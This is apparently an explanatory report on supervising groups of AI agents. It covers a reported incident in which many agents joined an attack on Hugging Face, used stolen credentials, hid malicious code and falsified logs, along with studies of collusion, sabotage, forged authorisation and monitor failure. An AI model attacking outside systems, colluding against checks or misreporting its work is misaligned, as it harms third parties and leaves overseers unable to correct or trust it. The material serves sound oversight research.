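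Participation in the attack spread within hours. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part before one agent demonstrated a way to read files from Hugging Face's servers. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined. One acknowledged in its reasoning that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

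It is unclear how much of this was conformity. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, an AI classifier that examined their reasoning classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as aiming to help their peers. An agent could have several motives, and Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications carefully. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a single internal research model, so many may have independently reached the same decision once they saw that the method worked.

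Peer pressure is easier to see in experiments the agents ran on themselves. Several needed a volunteer to risk failing its own task so that the others could learn something. One agent promised to volunteer and then tried to put it off by two hours. A second agent told it that the result would help hundreds of agents and asked it to honour its commitment. In its reasoning, the reluctant agent mentioned a gut feeling against throwing away its remaining budget, but it appears to have gone ahead.

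A chain of command also developed, although nobody had put any agent in charge. One agent had an unusually large remaining budget and received a file of notes from the agent that had started the board. While it was active, it sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that OpenAI thinks training its agents to work under an orchestrator helped make them defer to one another.

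### Objections that stayed inside the group

A few agents objected. One recognised the attack as malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another kept using stolen credentials but would not reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines, because it considered doing so a serious ethical risk. A third found access to an email account and considered emailing a researcher to request a private dataset, but first asked the board for consent or a veto. A fourth agent vetoed the message as social engineering, and the third obeyed.

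That veto was real peer oversight, and it worked even though the agent that issued it had probably taken part in the attack too. But other chances to veto meant little. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and proceeded when nobody did. Agents mostly used holds and vetoes to protect their joint projects from each other's mistakes, and only occasionally to protect anyone outside the group.

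Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that did. Some thought it was not their job, and others saw no way to do it but didn't look for one. At least one posted its concern on the message board where the attack was being organised. In the DeepMind case study, by contrast, 24 of 100 agents raised the alarm.

Selection may explain part of the difference. The Cooperative AI Foundation argues that an agent was unlikely to find OpenAI's message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the board collected agents that were open to joining in. The conditions of the test were also unusual. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models were operating under reduced safeguards and that the internal model was the main driver.

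A small experiment found much less willingness to follow a peer. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave single agents a software repair that they could not complete without editing a protected test. Some were told that another agent had edited the test, and that the edit had either gone unpenalised or been reversed as a violation. In 104 such episodes with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, no agent followed the example. But when a forged message claimed that a person had authorised the edit, Sol, with a full set of tools, made it in two of seven episodes.

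However, in most of those 104 episodes, the instructions told the agent never to treat a peer's behaviour as permission. Only 16 of the episodes with an unpunished peer lacked that warning. A brief report about a single stranger also puts much less pressure on an agent than hundreds of active colleagues with a working method. The experiment suggests that a clear rule against following peers can work in a short task, but it does not show that the rule would have held on OpenAI's message board.

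### Fixing prices without a private channel

Collusion, unlike conformity, requires agents to coordinate. Anthropic tested for collusion with a Bertrand game, in which sellers of the same product set prices and buyers go to the cheapest. Three to eight agents played repeatedly. They all paid the same wholesale price, and each had the goal of maximising its own profit.

In a single round, competition should push the price down to cost, because any seller can take the whole market by charging slightly less. Repetition changes this. Suppose n sellers agree on a high price that yields a total profit of Π per round, so each earns Π/n. A seller that undercuts the others earns nearly Π once, then nothing if a price war follows. If each seller values a profit in the next round at a fraction δ of the same profit now, sticking to the agreement pays when

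(Π/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ Π, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Collusion requires a δ of at least 0.67 with three sellers and at least 0.875 with eight. Adding sellers therefore makes collusion harder, but patient sellers can still sustain it.

Anthropic found that the agents began colluding almost immediately when they had a private channel, and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Matching prices alone do not prove collusion, because competition also makes prices equal, though it brings them close to cost. Anthropic calls this behaviour collusion but does not report where these prices settled.

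Reviewers could trade approvals in a similar way. Suppose each agent in the repository earns credit when its own changes are accepted, and the log shows who approved what. An agent could approve the changes of those that approve its own and be strict with the rest. None of them would have to propose the arrangement, because they could all see the approvals in the log, so a ban on private messages would not prevent it. Hiding the names of authors and reviewers and assigning reviews at random would make favours harder to return, although a copy might recognise its own style of code.

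### Drexler, Yudkowsky and the case for mutual checking

People have long disagreed about whether much more advanced AIs could be relied on to check one another. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could safely use very capable systems they did not trust by making them evaluate and compete with each other. He returned to the subject in *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022).

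He argues that collusion depends on conditions that people can control. AI systems can deceive the people in charge only if every system able to expose the deception goes along with it. People can increase the number of such systems, train them differently, give them separate tasks and reward them for finding faults in each other's work. They can also deny them a shared memory or a way to communicate. If each system independently has a 90% chance of going along, everyone in a group of ten will do so 35% of the time, compared with only 4% for a group of thirty.

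Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects the assumption of independence behind this calculation. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he argues that sufficiently intelligent agents could coordinate by reasoning about each other's code, and that a group of them could probably act as a single agent. In his example, one AI designs a machine and another checks the design. They have different secret goals, and neither goal includes human welfare. The designer commits to sharing the gains with any checker that approves the design. If the checker can verify this commitment, it has a reason to approve, even though the two have never exchanged a message. People cannot join such a bargain because they cannot verify the code.

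The idea of coordinating through code has a mathematical basis. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Bárász, Christiano, Fallenstein and colleagues studied programs that can read one another's source code before choosing whether to cooperate. One such program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two programs of this kind cooperate with each other, and neither can be exploited by a program that defects. But these are short programs that reason with formal proofs, and nobody knows how to prove anything comparable about a large neural network. Copies might cooperate without a proof, since each could expect the other to choose as it does. Even then, cooperation is not guaranteed. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma that Anthropic ran, the agents all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time.

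In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano objects that Yudkowsky concentrates on what the AIs would want. He argues that developers can keep training until they find a system that raises compelling objections to other systems' proposals, without having to persuade a checker to oppose the designer. In his view, Yudkowsky's argument holds only if two separate claims are both true: that AIs will cooperate with each other, and that training on results people can verify won't produce useful checkers.

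The second claim seems more important. Training can reward good objections only where somebody can tell they are good, and a checker might behave well in those cases and differently in the rest. The debate experiments give some support to both sides. Training a critic kept a weaker judge's verdicts reliable for longer, but in early runs the critic learned to exploit the judge instead.

The attack on Hugging Face met almost none of Drexler's conditions, so it does not refute him. The agents ran mostly on one model, had similar tasks and could talk freely. But the attack shows how hard the conditions are to maintain. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, and it had erased an earlier message board two days before the agents built new ones. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes a similar case from the UK's AI Security Institute, in which instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code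 repositories to coordinate across separate test runs.

The agents also did not need the sophisticated bargaining that Yudkowsky describes. They mostly shared what they found without asking for anything in return, and explicit trades were rare. At least one agent refused to take part, but the attack continued because that agent told nobody who could stop it. Drexler's argument that a single honest member can break up a conspiracy therefore works in practice only if the dissenter has a reason to report and a person who will receive the report.

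### A strong copy or a weaker stranger

A wide capability gap makes independent review harder to get. In the payroll repository, the only reviewers available for the tax module may be another copy of the strong agent and a weaker model from a different company.

Suppose a copy of the strong agent would find 80% of the faults in code written by others, and a weaker model would find 50%. If a share s of the strong agent's own faults come from a blind spot that the copy shares completely, the copy finds only 0.8 × (1 − s) of them. The weaker model is then the better reviewer when s is above 0.375. If s is 0.5, the copy finds 40% of the faults, the weaker model 50% and the two together 70%, provided that either can block the change and they otherwise err independently. Using both costs more and blocks more good work, but the weaker model can catch faults in the blind spot and the copy catches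 more of the others.

These figures hold only if the weaker model is equally good at finding both kinds of fault. But it may have the same blind spot, because companies train their models on similar data. If strong models become more alike as they improve, using a second strong model from another company will solve less of the problem over time.

The choice of checker is different when the concern is deliberate sabotage, because a copy may share the agent's hidden aim and approve everything. Yudkowsky's bargain requires a checker able to verify the other side's commitment, so a weak model probably couldn't take part. But a strong agent wouldn't need to bargain with a checker it could fool.

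The evidence favours reviewers that differ somewhat from the author, but it does not show how much ability is worth giving up for that difference. Goel and colleagues found that a model trained on a weaker model's labels gains more when the two are less alike. The Cooperative AI Foundation recommends monitors from a different model family, because whatever misleads one copy is likely to mislead the others. But in Elasky and colleagues' debate experiments, a copy of the author made a useful critic, so copies are far from sharing all their blind spots.

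Zhang also tested teams of three agents that shared a repository and a message board. Teams that combined Sol, Fable and Gemini recognised that their task was contradictory in 19 of 21 episodes, compared with 14 of 21 for teams of three Sols. In the mixed teams, Sol often diagnosed the problem first, Fable told the others what not to do and reported the problem, and Gemini checked the claim against the rules. Agents usually inspected the code themselves before acting on another agent's diagnosis. The difference between the teams could be due to chance. All three models are also fairly strong, so the experiment did not test whether a mix of weaker models can do better than copies of a stronger one.

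An organisation could make that comparison itself by collecting faults that the strong agent made and failed to notice, then measuring how many each candidate reviewer finds. This tests ability and independence together, and is more informative than a general benchmark or a set of artificial faults. It would still overstate how good a reviewer the copy is, because the collection can include only faults that somebody eventually found, and faults that every strong model overlooks are the least likely to be found.

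## One supervisor, several centres of authority, or a market

Even after a group has measured which reviewer finds the most faults, it still has to decide who appoints the reviewers and who rules when they disagree. It could give these powers to a single supervising agent, divide them among several agents that compete for followers, or leave these decisions to a market.

The available arrangements depend on who owns the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent and the systems they run on. It can appoint a supervisor, hold votes or run an internal market, and it can switch between these at any time. The payroll repository is in this setting.

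Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment and accept common rules, which they write together or take from a mediating party such as the operator of a marketplace. Each organisation still governs its own agents, so a supervisor over all the agents needs every organisation's consent. In an open environment, such as the public internet, nobody can appoint such a supervisor, and agents treat unknown counterparties as untrusted by default.

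An organisation decides whether to deploy its agents in a new setting, whatever models it has. If the company in the payroll example let its strong agent deal with strangers' agents on the open internet, it could no longer put one supervisor over both sides.

### Three tiers of medical agents

The best experimental case for hierarchy comes from medicine. In many hospitals a nurse deals with routine cases and passes worrying ones to a physician, who may call in a specialist. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) gave a group of language models the same structure in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*.

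One model reads the case and recruits agents with suitable roles. A second model, the router, assigns each recruit to one of three tiers. Each agent that handles the case reports a risk level from low to critical, its confidence, its reasoning, and whether the next tier should review the case. The case moves up if any agent in the tier asks for this or if the tier agrees on it after discussion. The tier above can refuse the case and send it back down with feedback. A final decision agent then reads all the opinions and discussion summaries and writes the verdict.

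Any agent can raise an alarm, but only agents higher up can dismiss it. The final agent can overrule all the others and none can overrule it, so the system is a hierarchy in the strict sense.

Kim and colleagues compared it with single models and with flatter groups on five sets of medical safety questions. The table gives the results on four of those sets when every method ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Higher scores are safer.

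| Method | Appropriate answers to risky prompts | Multiple-choice safety questions | Triage decisions | Attacks with images resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no examples | 48.5% | 90.8% | 53.2% | 84.7% |
| One model playing every role | 57.9% | 87.0% | 55.1% | 89.2% |
| Majority vote | 54.4% | 85.2% | 54.1% | 78.6% |
| Debate among agents | 60.6% | 86.0% | 55.5% | 87.4% |
| Three tiers | 64.6% | 92.0% | 62.0% | 90.3% |

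On the fifth set, about medical ethics, the tiers and the debate scored almost the same. The lead on multiple-choice questions is too small to mean much, since the best single-model method reached 91.3% and scores varied by about two points between runs. The advantages on risky prompts and triage look more substantial. The final agent also received worked examples in its prompt, but examples alone raised a single model's scores by two points at most.

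The tiers seem to matter. When Kim and colleagues put all the agents into one tier, safety fell by more than 3%, and it fell furthest when every agent had the role of a top-tier specialist. A clinician can also join as a further level of review. Agents often requested this review even when they were over 90% confident, because they had judged the risk high or critical. In a separate study, clinicians' feedback raised triage accuracy from 40% to 60%.

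The experiment used questions with written answers, and AI models marked some of those answers. It did not test supervision of an agent through hours of work. But the flatter groups did worse on the same questions with the same model.

### Putting the strongest model at the bottom

Most of these comparisons used one model throughout, and tests that mix models of different ability are rare in this field. Kim and colleagues ran one such test, arranging OpenAI models in tiers from weakest at the bottom to strongest at the top, and also in the reverse order.

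Putting stronger models in the higher tiers was less safe than putting them in the lower tiers, although human hierarchies usually promote the most able people. The safer order did about as well as using the strongest model in every tier, cost less, and beat the worse arrangements by over 2%.

The lowest tier sees every case, and the tiers above see only what it passes on. Suppose there are two tiers, the lower one settles 80% of cases, and a strong agent is right 95% of the time and a weak one 70%. Together they are right on 90% of cases if the strong agent is at the bottom (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.7), but only 75% if the weak agent is. In practice, the lower tier would pass up the harder cases, which favours having some strength at the top, but a weak agent is also poor at recognising which cases are hard.

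Removing agents pointed the same way. Safety fell most without the lowest tier and least without the highest. (The lowest tier had three agents in this test and the highest had one, so part of the difference may come from the number removed.)

In descending order of ability, the strongest agent does the first check, and the weaker agents above it have the authority to reject its warnings. A weaker agent could therefore reject a warning it does not understand. This would do limited damage because the final agent still reads the original opinion, but that agent must then judge who was right.

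If the strong agent in the lowest tier is dishonest, it could call a dangerous case harmless and try to keep it from being escalated. The escalation rule offers some protection, since one colleague's request is enough. If two weaker colleagues each notice 60% of such cases independently, at least one of them raises the alarm 84% of the time. If the rule required a majority of the three agents, both colleagues would have to notice, which happens only 36% of the time.

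Kim and colleagues tested sabotage by adding agents instructed to rate risks as low, justify doing little and resist escalation. Safety declined as the number of saboteurs grew, but remained higher than in two other medical multi-agent systems. The test varied the number of hostile agents but not their capability. It is still unknown whether a weaker majority can contain one strong saboteur in such a system.

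### A supervisor with its own incentives

The medical agents check one another because they are instructed to. In *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, Ray (2025) uses economic theory, without any language models, to study what happens when checking takes resources and the supervisor does only as much of it as suits its own interests.

In the model, a designer employs n workers and a supervisor. A worker that puts in effort e bears a cost of ce²/2, where a better worker has a lower c. The designer cannot see anyone's effort, only a noisy measure of the team's total output. The variance of the noise is

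G(n)σ² / m

G(n) grows faster than the team does because large teams are harder to measure. The basic level of uncertainty is σ². The supervisor does m units of monitoring at a cost of k each, and a better supervisor has a lower k.

All the agents receive a fixed payment plus a share of measured output, and all of them dislike variation in what they receive, to a degree r. (Ray's reason for assuming this of software is that a very low payment could exhaust an agent's budget and shut it down.) A supervisor whose share is β then spends

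m = βσ × √(rG(n) / 2k)

The supervisor monitors because noise makes its own income unpredictable, not because it is rewarded for catching anyone. A larger share exposes it to more noise and so gives it more reason to monitor. More accurate measurement also steadies the workers' pay, so the designer can pay them less for bearing risk. But a supervisor with a larger share bears more risk itself and wants compensation for it.

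If one unit of output is worth q, the best share for each worker is

b = q − 2cσ × √(rkG(n) / n)

and the designer earns b²/2c per worker. Ray concludes that the best supervisors should watch the best workers. The formula shows why when two teams have the same size. Set q at 1 and 2σ√(rG(n)/n) at 0.2. Let the good team have a c of 1 and the poor team a c of 2, and let the good supervisor have a k of 1 and the poor one a k of 4.

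| | Good supervisor | Poor supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Good workers | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Poor workers | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Pairing the good supervisor with the good team and the poor supervisor with the poor team yields a total of 0.33, compared with 0.27 when the supervisors are swapped. The good supervisor adds 0.14 to the good team but only 0.08 to the poor one, because capable workers respond more to rewards, and accurate measurement lets the designer reward them more strongly.

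Ray also finds that a supervisor is worth hiring only at moderate levels of uncertainty. When output is easy to measure, an automatic monitor is enough, as in a repository where tests would settle nearly every question. When output is very hard to measure, the supervisor costs too much to motivate. As uncertainty grows, the designer therefore shrinks the team rather than paying for more supervision, and the supervisor of a smaller team does less monitoring.

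In this model, a "good" supervisor is one that needs less effort to reach a given accuracy. Any supervisor can be as accurate as required if it makes enough effort, whereas a weak reviewer may be unable to find a fault in the tax module however long it looks. The model's supervisor can be lazy but cannot lie, take a bribe or pursue an aim of its own. The model also draws supervisors and workers from separate pools, but the payroll repository has only one strong agent. If that agent becomes the supervisor, a weaker one has to write the tax module. The matching result does not cover this choice, which most unequal groups face.

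### When the supervisor fails

A single supervisor is a single point of failure, an objection Horling and Lesser made to hierarchies long before language models. The problem is worse when the supervisor is itself a language model, because the same misleading input or hidden flaw can affect its verdicts on every agent beneath it. The medical system has several agents in its lower tiers to guard against individual error, but it still ends with one agent that no other agent in the group can correct.

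An organisation that wants to supervise its most capable agent has to choose between a copy of that agent, which has many of the same blind spots, and a weaker model, which may not understand the work. Nested oversight would divide the capability gap between the weaker model and the agent into smaller steps, but Engels and colleagues expect it to fail most of the time in three of their four games if the gap is wide.

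In a hierarchy, a weak supervisor can still restrain a strong subordinate by controlling its permissions, though a cautious supervisor will also block good work. When the strongest agent is the supervisor, only those who can dismiss it can restrain it, and under singular governance those are people.

### A chief in name

Anthropic tested whether putting an agent in charge helps a large group get work done. It asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game over 12 hours. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic told some groups only to form teams and cooperate. It gave others a list of teams to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. In the remaining groups, it made one agent the "CEO" and told the others to take assignments from that agent.

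All three versions produced similarly bad games. The games ran at unplayable speeds, and their interfaces made no sense to human players.

The choice of model made far more difference. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the code and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but few were merged into the program because they conflicted with one another. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, mainly by staying out of other agents' files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files and still merged most of their changes.

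This is weak evidence against hierarchy. If every game goes badly, the benefits of a better structure are hard to detect. The chief's authority also came only from a sentence in the prompt, and the chief was the same model as the other agents, so it had no better judgement to contribute. A more capable chief, or one that controlled what went into the program, might have done better. The main hope for the title was that it would rescue agents that cannot coordinate, and the experiment does suggest that naming a leader will not do this.

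It also did not measure oversight. A chief that assigns work may be bad at noticing that a colleague has hidden a fault, and an organisation could want a chief to assign work but not to look for hidden faults.

### Peers with an arbiter

In Anthropic's other large experiment, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source programs. They had identical instructions, a shared forum and no leader, and they reviewed each other's findings. A separate arbiter agent, which did not direct the others, made the final decision on whether each finding was valid and new.

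The group, running on Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Agents that worked alone on assigned parts of the code found 21 flaws while generating 6.5 million tokens. The group found about three times as many flaws per token, but roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the core directories, where the lone agents had not been allowed to work. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable within the core directories.

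The two approaches found only 12 of the same flaws, so an organisation could find more by using both. Agents in the group chose where to search, built tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw without anyone assigning the work. The same arrangement with Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws.

An arbiter of this kind has much less power than a supervisor. It can reject a finding, but it cannot direct or stop an agent's search. If it fails, the list of findings becomes unreliable, but the search continues. A fairly weak arbiter can also do the job, because anyone can confirm many security flaws by running the attack. An arbiter for the tax module would have to decide questions that cannot be settled this way.

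Anthropic did not run the search with either the peer review or the arbiter removed, so nobody can say how much each contributed. All the searchers in a group were the same model, and none had an incentive to cheat. Nothing in the design would prevent a much stronger searcher from dominating the forum, though it would still have to get its findings past the arbiter.

### Centres that compete for members

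A group can have several leaders instead of one. Suppose each of the weaker agents working in a larger payroll repository chooses an agent to review and merge its changes, and can switch to another if that reviewer treats it badly. No reviewer has authority over everyone, and the possibility that agents will leave might keep each reviewer honest.

Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma*, work out when that threat is strong enough. In their model, an agent can act alone at a cost of κ per round or join a group of m members that splits the cost, so that each pays κ/m. One member is the centre, which makes the decisions. The others, the delegates, each lose ℓ per round because they no longer control their own affairs. Joining pays if the saving covers this loss:

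κ − κ/m ≥ ℓ

In each round, the centre can exploit a delegate by taking an amount d from it. A delegate that finds out can leave, but only after L rounds, when the current period of delegation ends. The game continues after each round with probability δ.

If one delegate leaves for good, the centre's share of the cost rises from κ/m to κ/(m − 1), an increase of κ/(m(m − 1)). In a small group that is a serious loss, while a large group barely notices. If an exploited delegate leaves with probability α, the centre has reason to behave as long as

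αδᴸ × κ / (m(m − 1)) ≥ d(1 − δᴸ)

The simulations used κ = 1, ℓ = 0.6, d = 0.4, δ = 0.99 and L = 5, with α at 1. With these values, a group needs at least three members to be worth joining. In a group of two, a delegate would bear 0.5 in costs and 0.6 in lost control, which is more than the cost of 1 for acting alone. The centre gains about 1.96 by exploiting one delegate for five rounds. If that delegate then leaves permanently, the centre loses 2.26 in a group of seven but only 1.70 in a group of eight. Groups of three to seven are therefore worth joining and keep the centre accountable, and thirty agents would need between five and ten centres for all of them to belong to such a group.

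Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then ran ten simulations, each with 30 agents running on the small model GPT-6 Luna. Five began with all the agents under one centre and five with every agent on its own. Each simulation had 20 periods of five rounds, and between periods agents could volunteer as centres, step down, join a centre or leave one. A delegate that had been exploited always left. It could not return at once, but before each later decision it had a 50% chance of regaining that option.

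Several centres arose in every run, however it began. At least two groups of accountable size coexisted in 117 of the 200 periods, 55 of them in runs that started with a single centre and 62 in the others. These arrangements did not last, although one run kept one for ten periods in a row. Groups generally grew as agents looked for lower costs, then exploited their members, lost them and formed again. Some groups reached 14 members, twice the accountable maximum.

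The delegates gained little from having a choice. After the first period, centres exploited delegates 53% of the time in runs that began with every delegate under one centre, and 42% of the time in runs that began with no centre. In the first group, centres took 104% of the total gains from cooperation, which left the delegates collectively worse off than if they had all acted alone. In the second group, centres took 92%.

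The theory assumes that a centre cannot replace a delegate that leaves. In the simulations, the centre often could, because other agents joined to lower their costs and former members came back. Leaving does little to punish a centre that soon finds a replacement.

A larger model chose to exploit delegates more often. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues showed GPT-6 Sol the situations that Luna agents had faced and recorded what Sol would have done. Both models volunteered to lead almost every time. Across 1,988 decisions as centre, Sol began to exploit at least one more delegate in 41.8%, compared with 31.8% for Luna. Where Sol would have exploited and Luna did not, Luna's explanations were mostly about the higher costs after delegates left, while Sol's were mostly about the new members who would replace them. Written explanations may not reveal what caused a decision, but Sol's reasoning matched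 how the groups behaved.

Sol only gave its view of Luna's situations and never led a group of Luna agents, so the experiment compares a strong and a weak model in the same position and does not test a group that contains both. The mathematics gives some idea of what might happen in such a group. In the simulations, victims could see all the exploitation they suffered, which in effect set α at 1. A much more capable centre could hide some of it, which would lower α. If α falls to 0.5, the largest accountable group shrinks from seven members to five. Below about one in eight, no group is both large enough to be worth joining and small enough to be accountable.

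Exit also depends on having an alternative. If only one agent in the repository can review tax code, the others cannot leave it for a rival, however many centres the rules allow. Under singular governance, the organisation could make leaving easier by shortening the period of delegation, since a centre then gains less before its members can react. In an open environment, agents can leave without permission, but they have more difficulty learning how a centre has treated its earlier members.

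### A market with caps on power

Markets take the competition further, because agents need not follow any leader. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose an elaborate market for AI agents. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task that people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents that buy and sell each other's skills. For example, an agent that can't produce a financial report alone might hire a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse them, and then write the summary itself, even if none of the four could do the whole job.

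Their proposal has four layers of defence:

- Market design sets the rules of trade. Agents have permanent identities tied to legal owners, put up deposits that they lose for malicious or negligent work, and pay taxes on the harm they cause to others. Automatic brakes slow or stop trading when activity becomes abnormal.
- Baseline safety governs entry. Each agent must show that it resists manipulation, accepts being switched off and runs inside its own restricted environment.
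- Monitoring looks for trouble while the market runs, including tight clusters of agents whose joint ability is growing quickly. Some of the thresholds stay secret, because agents could otherwise learn to keep just below them.
- Regulation supplies liability, insurance, common standards and measures against monopoly from outside the market.

In a market, careful agents could lose business to careless ones because safety checks take time and money, a problem familiar from other industries. Tomašev and colleagues propose safety certificates that would let agents charge more, though they admit that the risk of a complex task is hard to price in advance.

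The proposal assumes that agents are strong at different things, so each needs the others. Its reason is that a frontier model is too expensive for most jobs, which leaves room for cheaper specialists. This may well describe a market in which one agent writes code and another reads contracts, but it fits less well if a single model becomes both better and cheaper at nearly everything. Even a highly skilled person hires help because their time is limited, but the owner of such a model can run more copies of it instead.

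The market and its overseers can also become unequal in capability. A better way of assigning tasks could suddenly make a whole network more capable, even if no individual agent improved. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that weaker AI systems might oversee stronger ones, but say that this needs more work as the stronger systems approach AGI.

To stop one agent, owner or group from taking over, the market would monitor concentrations of computing power, tax excessive accumulation, investigate apparent power-seeking, and cut the resources of any agent whose abilities jump past a threshold. It would also divide trade into compartments, so that an agent that runs code could call on one with access to data only through a monitored gateway. A monitor can enforce these limits on resources and connections without being as clever as the agent it restrains. Deposits are a weaker safeguard because a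 successful agent can afford to lose a few.

No one has built the whole system, and Tomašev and colleagues describe many of its components as open research problems. They hope that the layers will fail on different occasions. If each of the four layers independently misses 20% of dangerous behaviour, all four will miss the same behaviour only 0.16% of the time. But the failures may not be independent. An AI judge decides whether a worker has met its contract, automated tests help to certify new agents, and AI tools watch the trading, so an agent that can fool one of them has a fair chance of fooling the rest.

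Experiments with trading agents also suggest that prices alone would not reveal domination. In Anthropic's Project Deal, the people whose weaker agents got worse bargains did not notice.

Although the proposal relies on competition, somebody has to keep the register of identities, hold the deposits and apply the brakes. That makes it a form of federated governance, in Reid and colleagues' terms, and it would not work among strangers on the open internet unless they first agreed on an operator. The operator would then hold many of a supervisor's powers. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture this machinery and switch off its safeguards or turn them against others. Splitting the register, deposits and brakes among separate bodies would make capture harder, as the separation of powers does in AgentCity, but would also slow the response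 to a fast-moving failure.

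## Shared records and the people who read them

Every arrangement described so far leaves some power with people, who can dismiss a supervisor, sit on AgentCity's panel or replace the operator of a market. When one agent heads a group, people can hold it accountable for the others. When no agent is in charge, people keep final control only if they can tell when the agents should be stopped and can stop them without the agents' help.

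Stopping the agents mostly depends on permissions. The company that owns the payroll repository can keep one account that no agent can access and use it to revoke credentials, freeze merges and restore earlier versions. This account should be able to suspend all the agents at once, because if the company stopped only one, the others could continue its work. To know when to use the account, the company needs a record of what the group did and somebody to read it, which DeepMind's whistleblowers did not have.

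### What the record has to contain

The usual record of a single agent is a transcript, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. A transcript contains the agent's instructions, its commentary and reasoning, the tools it called and what those tools returned.

Transcripts are less informative when agents act on each other's word. Suppose a weak agent changes a tax table because the strong agent told it that the finance department had approved the change. The weak agent's transcript shows an approved edit. To learn whether the approval was real, a person has to follow the message back to its source. For each action, the record therefore needs to show:

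- which agent acted, including its model, version and run, under a name that the agent cannot choose for itself;
- on whose authority it acted, with every step of delegation back to a person;
- what it had seen, including other agents' messages;
- what it did and when, as recorded by the machine that carried out the command;
- what it told other agents, and which of them read it.

Missing details of this kind slowed Wijk and colleagues' investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's agents named themselves, and the investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project, when it was part of two agents' names. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had happened to look up the time. Resets erased parts of some transcripts along with the agents' memory of what they had done. One agent saw its own messages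 on the board but did not remember sending them.

### What separate logs can miss

People who read transcripts one at a time can miss what a group is doing, even when the set is complete. If two reviewers trade approvals, the approvals in each one's log look reasonable. The trade shows up only when somebody counts how often each reviewer approved the other's work.

An employee who handles alerts from hundreds or thousands of agents will read summaries of summaries, and no single transcript may make coordination among the agents obvious. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* expects this to become the main weakness of monitoring. If each of three layers of summary keeps a detail 80% of the time, the detail reaches the employee 51% of the time. If the evidence consists of two details in different agents' logs, both reach the employee only 26% of the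 time. A monitor for a group should therefore also search the combined record for patterns such as traded approvals, repeated instructions or a sudden shared interest in one file.

### How METR investigated 1,200 agents

Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct what the agents did from records that OpenAI supplied in stages. On the first two of their three visits, they worked with up to 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how much these covered, they took random messages from the agents' board and had an AI agent look for the transcript each came from. It traced three of 15 messages about the attack. A more detailed search by OpenAI traced six, so the first search had missed at least half of the traceable messages. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity.

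For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and selected transcripts that mentioned the board's location, which brought the total to about 1,300. In a new sample of 100 messages, the search found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their data wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is plausible, although one miss in 100 is also compatible with those agents having written only about 95%.

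The larger collection changed the investigators' account of what had happened and added detail to it. According to Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, the investigators learned only on the third visit that one agent had coordinated much of the work and that agents had falsified their own logs. Neither fact was clear from an earlier collection of hundreds of long transcripts, chosen by searching for suspicious terms.

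Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents often managed sub-agents. The reading used roughly $400,000 of model time, or about $300 per transcript. Sol searched the whole collection twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping peers. It listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, and wrote up what they found.

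These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than three people could absorb in the time they had. Wijk and colleagues did not get to read much of the output on large joint projects or on team structures, the two sweeps that dealt most directly with group behaviour.

They also found the analysis agents unreliable. One agent left a large amount of data out of a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early sweep for deception found none of the falsified logs. A later one found them in 96 transcripts but overlooked those of the agent that had started the board.

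The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless description. One analysis agent reported this without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to recheck the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the submission. Wijk called the analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express's *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

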